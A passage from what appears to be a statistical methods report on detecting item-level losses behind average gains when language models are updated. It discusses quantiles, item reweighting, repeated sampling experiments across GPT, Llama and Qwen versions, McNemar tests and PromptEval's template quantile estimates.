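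Five clusters allow 32 combinations of signs, so a one-sided test of a single quantile at the 5% level detects a fall only if the quantile fell in all five. With four clusters there are 16 combinations, and even a fall in all four has a p-value of .06. Each cluster must also contain enough items to estimate its own 10th percentile, so the test suits five languages with several hundred items each, but not 50 passages with ten questions each.

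### How the choice of items moves the percentile

Correct standard errors don't help if the percentile depends on arbitrary choices about which items to include. Suppose a set has 60 hard items and 440 easy ones. An update lowers each hard item's pass probability from .40 to .20 and raises each easy item's from .90 to .95.

| Evaluation set | Old mean | Old 10th percentile | New 10th percentile | Change |
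|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hard and 440 easy items | .84 | .40 | .20 | −.20 |
| The same, with 200 easy items duplicated | .86 | .90 | .95 | +.05 |
| The same, with 15 hard items removed | .85 | .90 | .95 | +.05 |

The models are the same in every row. Duplicating easy items or removing a few hard ones moves the old version's mean by at most 2 points but its 10th percentile by 50. This turns the new version's 20-point fall at the 10th percentile into a 5-point gain. The 10th percentile moves so much because hard items make up 12% of the original set but less than 10% of the other two. If difficulty varied more smoothly, the shift would be smaller but in the same direction.

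Benchmark designers often make such choices. HellaSwag's designers deliberately made its common-sense questions harder by keeping wrong answers that had fooled earlier models. Other designers shorten benchmarks to save money. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortening methods, describes one that keeps the items that best match and separate models' general capability, and warns that the shortened benchmark measures something different and needs its own validation. This method tends to discard items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, but anyone looking for losses behind an average gain would want to keep those items.

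Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, used 36 models to study the balance of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, meaning how evenly a model performed across each benchmark's subdomains. They divided each benchmark into between 2 and 20 subdomains by grouping questions to which a model gave similar predictions. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighed geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers then removed overly similar items, taking more from the less balanced benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same on the balanced benchmarks but shifted significantly on the unbalanced ones, so redundant items had been affecting the averages.

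Their measure, called Harmony, is less suited to finding a weak lower tail. It gives each subdomain a share p proportional to

w · exp(−((accuracy − mean)/b)²),

where w is the subdomain's share of the items and b sets the scale. Harmony is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are equal, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. Now suppose a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other. Both halves are 20 points from the mean of 70%, so their shares are equal and Harmony is a perfect 1. Conversely, if a model has the same accuracy on two subdomains that contain 90% and 10% of the items, Harmony is only .47 although there is no weak area to find. Even a benchmark that is balanced in every respect needn't resemble what people ask a model to do.

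### Reweighting to real usage

An evaluator who knows the mix of real requests can correct the mix of items by weighting each item's check loss. The weight is the share of real requests in the item's group divided by that group's share of the evaluation set. Without covariates, this amounts to sorting the scores and adding up their weights from the lowest score until the sum reaches a share τ of the total weight. The score at that point is the estimated τ-quantile.

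In the earlier set of 20 Portuguese and 80 English items, the update raised the 10th percentile from .40 to .50. If only 5% of real requests are in Portuguese, weighting the items to match gives each Portuguese item a weight of .25 and each English item about 1.19. Because the Portuguese items then carry only 5% of the total weight, the 10th percentile lies among the weaker English items, and the update lowers it from .80 to .70. For an operator with that traffic, the update made the lower tail worse, although the unweighted analysis shows an improvement of the same size.

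Weighting reduces precision when it relies heavily on a few items. If 60% of requests were in Portuguese, the 20 Portuguese items would each need a weight of 3 and the 80 English items a weight of .5. An average over the 100 items would then be roughly as precise as one over 50 equally weighted items. Weighting also can't represent a language that has no items in the set, and it works only if the items in each group are as hard as real requests from that group. If the Portuguese items are all exam questions and the Portuguese requests are mostly for help with letters, correcting the share of Portuguese won't fix the estimate of the lower tail. The results also depend on the choice of groups, particularly if the groups overlap or aren't clearly defined.

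Outside evaluators usually lack the necessary data, which are mostly in the private request logs of vendors and large customers. Even a vendor usually lacks correct answers to real requests, so it may be able to use its logs to set weights but not as test items. As Ailem and colleagues note, the distribution of prompts that an evaluation should represent is usually not well defined, and it differs from one application to another. A public benchmark may therefore need a different set of weights for each user.

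DiagnosticIQ is a partial exception. Air handling units account for 58% of its questions, and De Silva and colleagues kept this imbalance because they are the most common equipment at most sites and offer the largest energy savings. Its scores therefore have a clearer meaning than those of most benchmarks. However, the share reflects how many rules the experts wrote for each type of equipment, not how often real alerts occur, so an operator with alert records could improve on it.

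### What mixed models add

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST publication that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks and worked out how the distinction affects error bars. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of their number, is valid for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, it gives intervals that are too wide because it includes variation from the choice of questions. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, NIST reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, an update could clearly lower benchmark accuracy while it remains uncertain whether generalized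 accuracy fell.

Their preferred method for estimating generalized accuracy is a generalized linear mixed model, which gave estimates similar to the simple average but with narrower intervals. It also identifies unusually hard questions, which may be faulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so an evaluator can't rely on such labels to identify the lower-tail items. Mixed models can also handle clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's paired test is a special case of a mixed model, as is the clustered version under an extra assumption.

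The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. Mixed models commonly assume that question difficulties follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. An average isn't very sensitive to this assumption, but a low percentile is, and a normal curve can hide part of a fall in the tail, as the beta distribution did earlier. The evaluator should compare the fitted distribution with the estimated difficulties before using a mixed model to describe the tail. This check cannot show that the population of "similar questions" exists outside the model or resembles what users ask.

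### Fixed regression suites

Developers who keep a fixed suite of regression evaluations do not need to define a population to answer the question the suite is meant to answer. If a new version breaks three of 40 critical prompts, that result holds for those prompts whether or not they share a template or resemble other requests. The only uncertainty is in the models' answers, and sampling each prompt repeatedly reduces it. With 20 answers from each version, a fall in accuracy from .90 to .60 on a single prompt has a standard error of about .13, so a test of that prompt alone would usually detect it. Testing all 40 prompts would require a stricter threshold.

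The reply is weaker when the developer uses the suite to decide on a release, because users will mostly send other prompts. The share of the suite's prompts that got worse, whether none or three in 40, doesn't show what share of users' requests got worse. Adding more answers per prompt can't help, because it gives no information about prompts outside the suite.

Quantile regression also adds little when the suite is fixed. The 10th percentile of 40 chosen prompts is the fourth-lowest score, and the developer can move it by adding easy prompts. A list of the prompts whose scores fell, with the size of each drop, is more informative and needs fewer assumptions. The percentile is more meaningful if the suite is the whole population, as when a company runs the same 200 prompts every night and nothing else. It can then describe the low end of the company's entire workload without inference to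 other items. If the company fills the same 200 templates with new text each night, the inputs vary and the population must again be defined.

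## Experiments that query successive model versions many times

Two experiments from 2026 estimated pass probabilities for successive versions of a model by asking each version the same items many times. One collected 50 answers per item and the other collected ten. In both, some items got much worse even though the average score rose. The experiments also show why a low quantile of the scores can miss such losses.

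### Three migrations between OpenAI models

Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in that order. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they sent each model the same 900 items, 50 times per item, and collected 135,000 responses. For each item, the requests differed only in the model name, and reasoning effort stayed at medium. They examined the two successive updates and the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, which a customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would make.

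The items were 500 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks after screening eleven candidates with 30 items each. They wanted items that at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time, because an item that every model always passes or always fails can't reveal a change. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro items and 8 of the 30 GPQA Diamond items qualified. The results therefore come from benchmarks selected for items with intermediate pass rates, which may contain more losses than an ordinary workload.

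For each item, they compared the two versions' counts of correct answers with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme if both versions had the same pass probability. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among the items declared changed to 5%. They classified an item as reliably changed if the difference remained significant under this procedure and the score moved by at least 20 points. They classified it as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and as inconclusive otherwise.

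| Migration | Benchmark | Change in mean (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
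| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

Reliable gains and reliable losses occur in all nine rows, including the six where the average rose. The rows are not independent, because they come from three models and the last three rows combine the two updates above them. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed reliably in the first update and 24% in the second, but only 15% changed across both updates, from GPT-5.4 to Sol, because some of the changes cancelled out.

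These counts probably underestimate the number of losses. An item that drops from 50 correct answers to 40 easily passes the significance test, but an item with a mid-range score must drop by more than the 20-point threshold to pass. In the first IFBench comparison, a prompt with a score of .70 would have had to fall to about .42 to count as a loss. Prompts with smaller losses are counted as inconclusive. Lowering the 20-point threshold to 10 raises the share of reliable losses in that comparison only from 8.3% to 9.0%.

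### What the permutation null rules out

Xu and Wu checked their procedure against a permutation null, the set of results it gives when the version makes no difference. For each item, they pooled the two versions' 100 answers, randomly assigned 50 to each version, and repeated the whole classification. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the share of "changed" items was 0.0% in every row of the table.

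That result follows almost automatically from the procedure. When no item has changed, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, so the 95th percentile of false findings has to be zero. The procedure gives a more useful guarantee when some items have changed. On average, at most about three of the 59 IFBench prompts declared changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 should be false findings.

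The null doesn't rule out changes in how OpenAI served the models. Xu and Wu collected all the GPT-5.4 answers first, then GPT-5.5's, then Sol's, so a fault or unannounced change during one of these periods would look like an effect of the version. Mixing the three models' requests throughout the fortnight would have avoided this. A second collection can also help show whether a gap persists. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) repeated two comparisons between successive model versions about a day after the first collection, and only one of the two gaps held.

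Knowing that a loss is reliable also reveals little about its cause. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes retraining a small, 4-billion-parameter model on the same data with a different random seed. In each of four pairs, the original and retrained models disagreed on between 90 and 144 exam items, with wins on both sides, while their mean accuracy agreed. A developer can therefore change which items a model passes without changing the training data. A customer whose prompt stops working has still lost something, but the loss needn't reflect a decision by the developer or a weakness in a particular subject.

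Each test concerns one item, so none of these results depend on the items being independent draws from a population, but extending the 8.3% to new prompts does. If the 300 IFBench prompts were an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 5% to 12%, or wider if prompts with similar instructions tended to fail together.

### From reliable losses to quantiles

Xu and Wu report shares of items, not quantiles, but one quantile follows from the IFBench result. Of the 300 prompts, 25 fell by at least .20 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the 8th percentile of the estimated paired changes (the 24th lowest) is −.20 or lower. The 10th percentile (the 30th lowest) would also be −.20 or lower if five of the 74 inconclusive prompts had fallen that far.

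Sampling noise can't explain this. Noise is greatest for a prompt with a pass probability of .50. With 50 answers from each version, the observed pass rate on such a prompt has a 3% chance of falling by .20 or more even if the true probability hasn't changed. If all 300 prompts were that noisy, only eight or nine would be expected to show a drop that large.

The losses on the 25 prompts were also large relative to the average gain. They lowered the mean by at least 1.7 points, so without them it would have risen by at least 3.6 points instead of 1.9.

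The paired changes don't determine the quantiles of the scores themselves. Suppose an old version scores .30 on 10 of 100 prompts, .50 on 40 and .90 on 50. An update lowers the scores on eight prompts by .25 each and raises the scores on ten by .39 each, so the mean goes up by 1.9 points. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Prompts that lost .25 | Prompts that gained .39 | Old 5th percentile | New 5th percentile |
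|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with an old score of .90 | All ten with an old score of .30 | .30 | .50 |
| Eight with an old score of .30 | Ten with an old score of .50 | .30 | .05 |

Both rows have the same list of paired changes, yet the 5th percentile rises by 20 points in one and falls by 25 in the other. Xu and Wu released every response and score, so anyone can calculate both kinds of quantile from their data.

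### How strict and loose scoring change the result

The size of a loss can depend on the scoring method. IFBench's official scoring program has a strict mode and a loose mode, which rechecks each response after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the mean fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 points under loose scoring.

Xu and Wu's breakdown of the responses shows that the difference came mainly from format failures. Out of 15,000 IFBench responses per model, those with a format failure rose from 771 to 1,352, while wrong answers rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. The update would be a real decline for a customer whose software needs an exact format, but someone who reads the responses, or whose software tolerates small deviations, would hardly notice a decline on average.

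The loose result is an average, in which gains on some prompts may have offset losses on others. It therefore doesn't show that the 13.3% of prompts whose scores fell reliably under strict scoring didn't fall under loose scoring. To assess the tail, an evaluator has to repeat the item-by-item analysis under each scoring rule.

Response length suits quantile regression better than pass rates do because it takes many different values. On IFBench, Sol's median request used 1,118 tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill), 13% more than GPT-5.5's 992. The 95th percentile rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613, so a customer who budgeted from the median would have underestimated the cost of the longest requests. The 5th percentile barely changed, going from 466 to 443.

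### Reliable change in Llama and Qwen

A few months earlier, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) had used repeated answers from smaller, open-weight models. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions were multiple-choice with ten options, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics.

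Cacioli judged the changes with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score moved by more than measurement error. The index divides an item's change in score by the standard error of that change and counts a result beyond ±1.96 as reliable. Llama's average rose by 1.6 points and Qwen's by 2.8. In the Qwen comparison, 15.3% of all items reliably improved and 12.7% reliably deteriorated. The published Llama figures conflict. One set gives 11.0% improved and 10.3% deteriorated, or 426 items in total, while another gives 321 improved and 270 deteriorated, or 591.

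The index is too lenient for items in the middle of the scale. Cacioli used one standard error for all items in a comparison, .085 for Llama and .055 for Qwen. These figures are small partly because most items produced the same result every time and so showed no noise. With them, a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But an item with a pass probability of .50 under both versions has a 50% chance of moving by at least that much. Cacioli acknowledges that the single standard error is a simplification and reports finding even more reliable change with separate ones for different levels of difficulty, but this doesn't alter the binomial calculation. Fisher's test, which Xu and Wu used, avoids the problem because it allows for each item's own level of noise.

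The study's permutation null doesn't correct for this leniency either. For Qwen, 306 items improved and 254 deteriorated, and the null's 95th percentile was 299 in each direction. Cacioli concludes that permuting the version labels could have produced the deterioration count. However, keeping the 560 changes and tossing a coin for the direction of each gives an average of 280 and almost the same 95th percentile. For Llama, the same calculation with 426 changes matches the null's 95th percentile of 229.

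A null of this kind appears to swap an item's ten old answers with its ten new ones as a block. It tests whether losses outnumber gains, not whether losses exceed noise, and losses will rarely outnumber gains when the average has risen. This null also weakens the Llama result. Cacioli reports that both Llama counts exceeded 229, but those counts, 321 and 270, came from the larger total. The shares that match the smaller total give about 220 gains and 206 losses, both below 229.

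The evidence that Qwen's losses were real is better. Of its 560 reliable changes, 472 (84.3%) were shifts of at least .40. At most 306 of those can have been improvements, so at least 166 items fell by .40 or more. Cacioli treated 652 items as analysable after excluding those at the floor or ceiling under both versions. If all 652 had an unchanged pass probability of .50, the noisiest case, only about 38 would appear to fall that far. Many Qwen items therefore did get much worse, even though their number "did not exceed" the null.

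Llama 3.1 got worse in physics, with .66 improvements for every deterioration, but improved in the other three subjects. Qwen 3 got worse in law, with a ratio of .80, and improved in the other three. Changes on individual items were almost unrelated between the two families, with a correlation of .11 across the 431 items that could be analysed in both. A list of prompts that one vendor's update damaged is therefore a poor guide to which prompts another vendor's update will damage.

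### When the low quantiles are already zero

Llama 3, the old version, failed 906 of the 2,000 questions on all ten attempts, so its observed score quantile is zero at every τ up to .45. No update could have lowered those quantiles, so a quantile regression at the 10th percentile would have shown no fall however many questions got worse. The Connecticut data have the same problem, because neither group had any income at that percentile. Llama 3 also passed 524 questions on every attempt, so its quantiles are 1 above τ = .74.

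| Old version | Always failed | Always passed | Values of τ where the score lies between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 906 (45.3%) | 524 (26.2%) | about .45 to .74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 953 (47.7%) | 763 (38.2%) | about .48 to .62 |

More answers per item would help only a little. An item with a pass probability of .05 has a 60% chance of failing all ten times, so some of the 906 items weren't truly at zero, but such an item can lose at most five percentage points. A quantile can't fall by more than its old value, so if the true 10th percentile is close to zero, no amount of sampling will reveal a large drop there.

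In the Llama comparison, Cacioli counted 163 reliable improvements and no deteriorations among items with an old score of .2 or less, and 105 deteriorations and no improvements among items with an old score of .8 or more. In the Qwen comparison, all the reliable changes among low-scoring items were improvements, and most of those among high-scoring items were losses. Some of this pattern is regression to the mean, because the same ten answers were used to sort the items and to measure their change. Part of it is also unavoidable, because an item can't fall by .20 if its old score was below .20.

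An item that falls from .90 to zero joins the lower tail and adds to the share of items at the floor. If the share of questions that the model always fails had grown from 45% to 51%, the median would have dropped to zero. An evaluator could therefore test for a fall at a τ just above the old share. For Llama, that means testing the median, which few people would consider part of the lower tail. Choosing τ after seeing the scores also requires the simultaneous bands described earlier or a fresh set of answers.

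Removing the items that the old version always fails would also restore some movement at the 10th percentile. But the percentile would then describe only the items the old version passes at least some of the time, and the evaluator would need one set of answers to choose those items and another to measure them.

An easy benchmark has the opposite problem. If the old version always passes 95% of the items, the 10th percentile of its pass probabilities is 1.00 and can't fall until more than about another 5% of the items drop below a perfect score. A low quantile is most useful on a benchmark between these extremes, where the weakest tenth of items have pass probabilities well above zero.

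### Workflow losses away from the hardest tasks

Company tests of AI agents show a similar pattern with a better measure of difficulty. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, published in July 2026 by Toloka, which runs its own model leaderboard, reports on 711 simulated business workflows in six domains, including airlines and logistics. An agent had to read records, apply a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka compared GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, at medium and very high reasoning effort. Each model tried each workflow five times.

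The average fell in all four comparisons, by 3.7 and 4.0 points for Sol and by 8.7 and 6.7 points for Terra, so the losses were not hidden by a rising average on the same tasks. But Sol had scored higher than GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent evaluations, so a customer relying on those scores would have expected an improvement.

Toloka estimated how hard each workflow was from the success rates of four other model configurations, so regression to the mean doesn't affect the grouping. For Sol at medium effort, the change was +0.1 points in the hardest fifth and −1.3 in the easiest. The largest falls, 7.9 and 5.4 points, were on workflows between the middle and the easy end. Scores in the hardest fifth had room to fall, since the four configurations succeeded on about 17% of attempts there, but an evaluator who looked only at those workflows would have missed the declines elsewhere.

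Toloka also counted cases in which a workflow succeeded in at least four of five attempts under GPT-5.5 but at most one of five under GPT-5.6. Across the four comparisons, it found 123 such regressions, involving 87 different workflows, and 30 fixes, meaning changes in the opposite direction. With only five attempts per model, a workflow whose pass probability stayed at .50 has a 3.5% chance of looking like a regression this strong. But when nothing has changed, chance is as likely to produce an apparent fix as a regression, so it is unlikely to explain more than about 30 of the 123 regressions.

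In about two-thirds of the strong regressions, the model either took an extra action, such as opening a duplicate support ticket, or wrote the wrong values to the right record. In one travel case, it correctly calculated a refund of $662 but issued $697. Very few of the regressions involved a failure to find information. Sol's decline on IFBench was also mostly due to inexactness, though the two tests have little else in common.

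To account for related tasks, Toloka grouped the workflows into 86 families by their identifiers and resampled whole families. This barely changed the confidence interval for Sol at medium effort, which was −5.6 to −1.9 points instead of −5.7 to −1.8. The result is harder to extend to other kinds of business because there were only six domains. A test based on the direction of change in each domain gave a p-value of .19 for the same comparison. Toloka also collected the GPT-5.5 results in April and May and the GPT-5.6 results in July, and says it can't rule out a hidden change in how OpenAI served the models.

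### Modelling paired changes instead

One response to the floor problem is to apply quantile regression to the paired changes instead of the scores, which does expose the losses. In the Qwen comparison, 12.7% of items reliably deteriorated, which required a fall of at least .20, so the 10th percentile of the observed paired changes was −.20 or lower. The 10th percentile of the old scores was already zero, so it couldn't fall. In Toloka's data, strong regressions make up 4.3% of all task comparisons, so the 4th percentile of the pooled changes is −.60 or lower.

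The reply works only if each item has enough answers. With ten from each version, an item with an unchanged pass probability of .50 has a 25% chance of appearing to fall by at least .20. If all 952 analysable Llama items had that pass probability in both versions, about 240 would appear to fall that far, or 12% of the full set. The 10th percentile of the observed changes would then be −.20 with no real change. The actual noise was lower because many items had pass probabilities near 0 or 1, but a raw quantile doesn't show how much lower.

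Xu and Wu's shuffling method can supply the missing comparison. The evaluator pools each item's answers, reassigns them at random to the two versions, and recalculates the 10th percentile of the changes each time. An observed 10th percentile well below the shuffled ones is evidence of real losses. Shuffling individual answers is essential because swapping whole blocks doesn't alter the size of any change.

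Using paired changes doesn't entirely remove the floor effect. Items that always fail under both versions have a change of zero, so adding more of them moves a low quantile towards zero. If Cacioli had included another 1,000 impossible questions, the 254 Qwen deteriorations would have been 8.5% of the set instead of 12.7%, and the 10th percentile would have risen to at least −.10. A low quantile of paired changes therefore depends on which items the evaluator included, as a score quantile does.

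As with scores, quantile regression on paired changes provides more information than sorting them only when it includes covariates, for instance to estimate how the size of the worst losses varies with prompt length. Neither Xu and Wu nor Cacioli fitted such a model, so their experiments support measuring paired changes but don't test quantile regression.

### What one answer per item misses

Both experiments also measured how much a single answer per item would have missed. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Their nine comparisons contained 202 reliable losses. In the single answers, 87 of these went from right to wrong, 105 showed no change and 10 went from wrong to right. The single answers went from right to wrong on 175 items in total, and only about half of those items were reliable losses. One pair of answers cannot be statistically significant,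 so the test detected none of the 457 reliable changes when it used single answers.

Cacioli compared the Llama classifications with one answer per item at temperature zero. The single answers showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 items that had changed reliably. They showed a change on 329 items, 83 (25%) of which the index classified as unchanged. Cacioli's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged items, but it is a share of the items flagged as changed. Only about 5% of unchanged items were wrongly flagged. Both error rates depend on the lenient index, so Xu and Wu's figures are safer to rely on.

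Models that look similar on one run can differ a lot in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 items of one set in each of three runs, whereas GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of the items in all three. The confidence intervals for their scores on the first run overlapped.

Most newer studies of version updates still rely on a single answer per prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how relevant passages are to search queries. From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, agreement with human grades rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one dataset and from 58.8% to 62.0% on the other. Yet the newer version got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that the older one had got right. From Llama 3 to 3.1, agreement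 rose by more than half, but the newer version got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that the older one had got right.

Yu and colleagues repeated their tests three times for the Gemini Flash series on one dataset, and overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. They take this as confirmation that the changes between versions were not noise. It does confirm this for the averages, but individual judgements can flip in both directions while the average stays the same, so the repeated runs don't show that the same judgements were lost each time.

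Single answers also make it harder to tell which items are at risk. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to open-weight models with one answer per item. They tested whether low confidence predicted which of the old version's correct answers the new version would get wrong. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen item the new version got wrong had lower confidence than a randomly chosen item it still got right, so .50 is no better than guessing. This probability was between .74 and .84 on MMLU-Pro, between .55 and .70 on a large set of mathematics problems, and between .44 and .64 on the HumanEval programming problems.

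The losses on multiple-choice questions were mostly on items the old version had only just got right. Many of these may have had middling pass probabilities, so the old version could have got them wrong on a second attempt. On harder mathematics and code, confidence is a weak guide to which items will be lost. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. This repaired some losses but gave up some of the new version's gains, and only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net benefit, of 1.8 points.

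### Why a test of the average can't replace a tail test

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test for paired yes-or-no results to find small drops in average accuracy after compression. The test uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. It computes the probability of at least the observed number of changes from right to wrong, assuming each change was equally likely to go either way.

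They applied it to compressed versions of Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items, or 20,282 for the larger Llama model. The table gives some of the results, with the two middle columns calculated from their reported totals.

| Version tested | Change in accuracy (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same model run again | +0.02 | 0.6% | 0.7% | .63 |
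| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit numbers | +0.04 | 4.3% | 4.4% | .60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and memory cache | −0.79 | 4.9% | 4.1% | .00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and memory cache | −0.29 | 2.2% | 1.9% | .025 |

Comparing the two versions item by item makes the test sensitive, because items on which they agree add no noise. But the test offsets losses against gains. The two compressed 8B models lost similar shares of items, 4.3% and 4.9%, and the test flags only the second because its gains didn't make up for its losses. That result is correct for the average, but it doesn't show how far individual items fell, which can't be measured with one answer per item.

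Rerunning the same model, or running it on different hardware or software, changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Compression changed more than that, so it probably altered some pass probabilities, but Kübler and colleagues didn't run the compressed models repeatedly to find out which ones.

One variant of their test comes closer to looking for a weak spot, because it finds the benchmark with the most significant drop and corrects for having searched all six. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, with a p-value of .21, but this variant gave a p-value of .014. The model may have got worse on one benchmark while its average barely changed. The evidence is modest, because they tested 13 compressed models and, if none had got worse, would still have had about a one in six chance of at least one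 p-value that low.

Evaluators use McNemar's test for version updates as well. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 552 agent tasks and reports that the pass rate rose from 60.5% to 65.8% (p = .004). The width of the confidence interval implies that around 110 tasks changed result, so roughly 40 must have gone from pass to fail. Each model tried each task only once, so there is no way to tell how many of the 40 were lasting losses.

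Kübler and colleagues also recommend reducing the test's compute by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 gave the same result every time. The remaining questions contained 86% of the changes that 4-bit compression caused. The other 14% were on questions that the original model had always passed or always failed. Removing those questions works well for detecting a drop in the average, but it is risky for an evaluator interested in severe losses, who most needs to find questions that go from always right to wrong.

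## Experiments that change the prompt or add irrelevant text

Some experiments use the same model throughout but reword the instructions, alter the layout or put irrelevant text in front of an item, then study how the results vary. The fixed wording and layout around an item are its prompt template, for example "Answer the following question", the letters beside the answer options and the line breaks between them.

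An experiment that changes the prompt or adds irrelevant text measures how sensitive one model is to its input. It provides no evidence about an update unless researchers repeat it with both versions, and even then they have to distinguish sensitivity from performance. Suppose the old version passes an item with probability .90 when the item appears alone and .50 when it follows irrelevant text, while the new version passes with probability .40 in both cases. The new version is less sensitive to the irrelevant text, but it performs worse with or without it.

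### How PromptEval estimates quantiles over templates

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating how a model's score varies across many prompt templates. A template's score is the share of items the model answers correctly with that template. Sorting the templates by score gives quantiles, as with items. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 5th percentile as the performance a user unfamiliar with prompt writing might get, and the 95th as what an expert could achieve.

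Measuring these scores directly is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates require 1.4 million answers from each model. The researchers collected them all for 15 open-weight models, which gave them true quantiles to check their estimates against. PromptEval itself uses only a small share of the answers:

1. Choose which template–item pairs to run. The algorithm repeatedly takes a template with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items.
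2. Fit an item-response model, the kind that exam designers use to separate pupils' ability from questions' difficulty. Here the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))), where θᵢ is the quality of template i and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the result for every pair that was left out.
4. Estimate each template's score by averaging its observed answers and its predictions, weighting each by the number of items it covers.
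5. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantile.

Step 2 uses all the answers to compute each template's estimate. If a template happened to get mostly hard items, the answers under other templates show that those items were hard, and the estimate is adjusted for this. A more elaborate version also makes θᵢ depend on features of the template's text, so answers under one template inform the estimates for similarly worded ones.

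Without this borrowing, the lower tail would be mostly noise. If a budget of two single-template evaluations is spread over 100 templates, each template is tested on only 2% of the items, or about five in an average MMLU subject. Even if every template had a true score of .70, the 5th percentile of the raw averages would be .40. The simplest version of PromptEval still did much better than raw averages on all three benchmarks tested.

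### Errors at the low end

Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate quantile estimates on MMLU using only as many model answers as two single-template evaluations require. They add that estimating extreme quantiles usually takes more answers than estimating the median.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) applies a simpler method to the same data. The method ignores which items each template received and fits a mixture of beta distributions to the templates' counts of correct answers. The table gives the average error across all quantiles, in percentage points. BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, and LMentry contains very simple language tasks.

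| Benchmark | Answers used | PromptEval, no text features | PromptEval with text features | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| MMLU | 600 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 1,500 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 300 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,500 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| LMentry | 300 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| LMentry | 1,500 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

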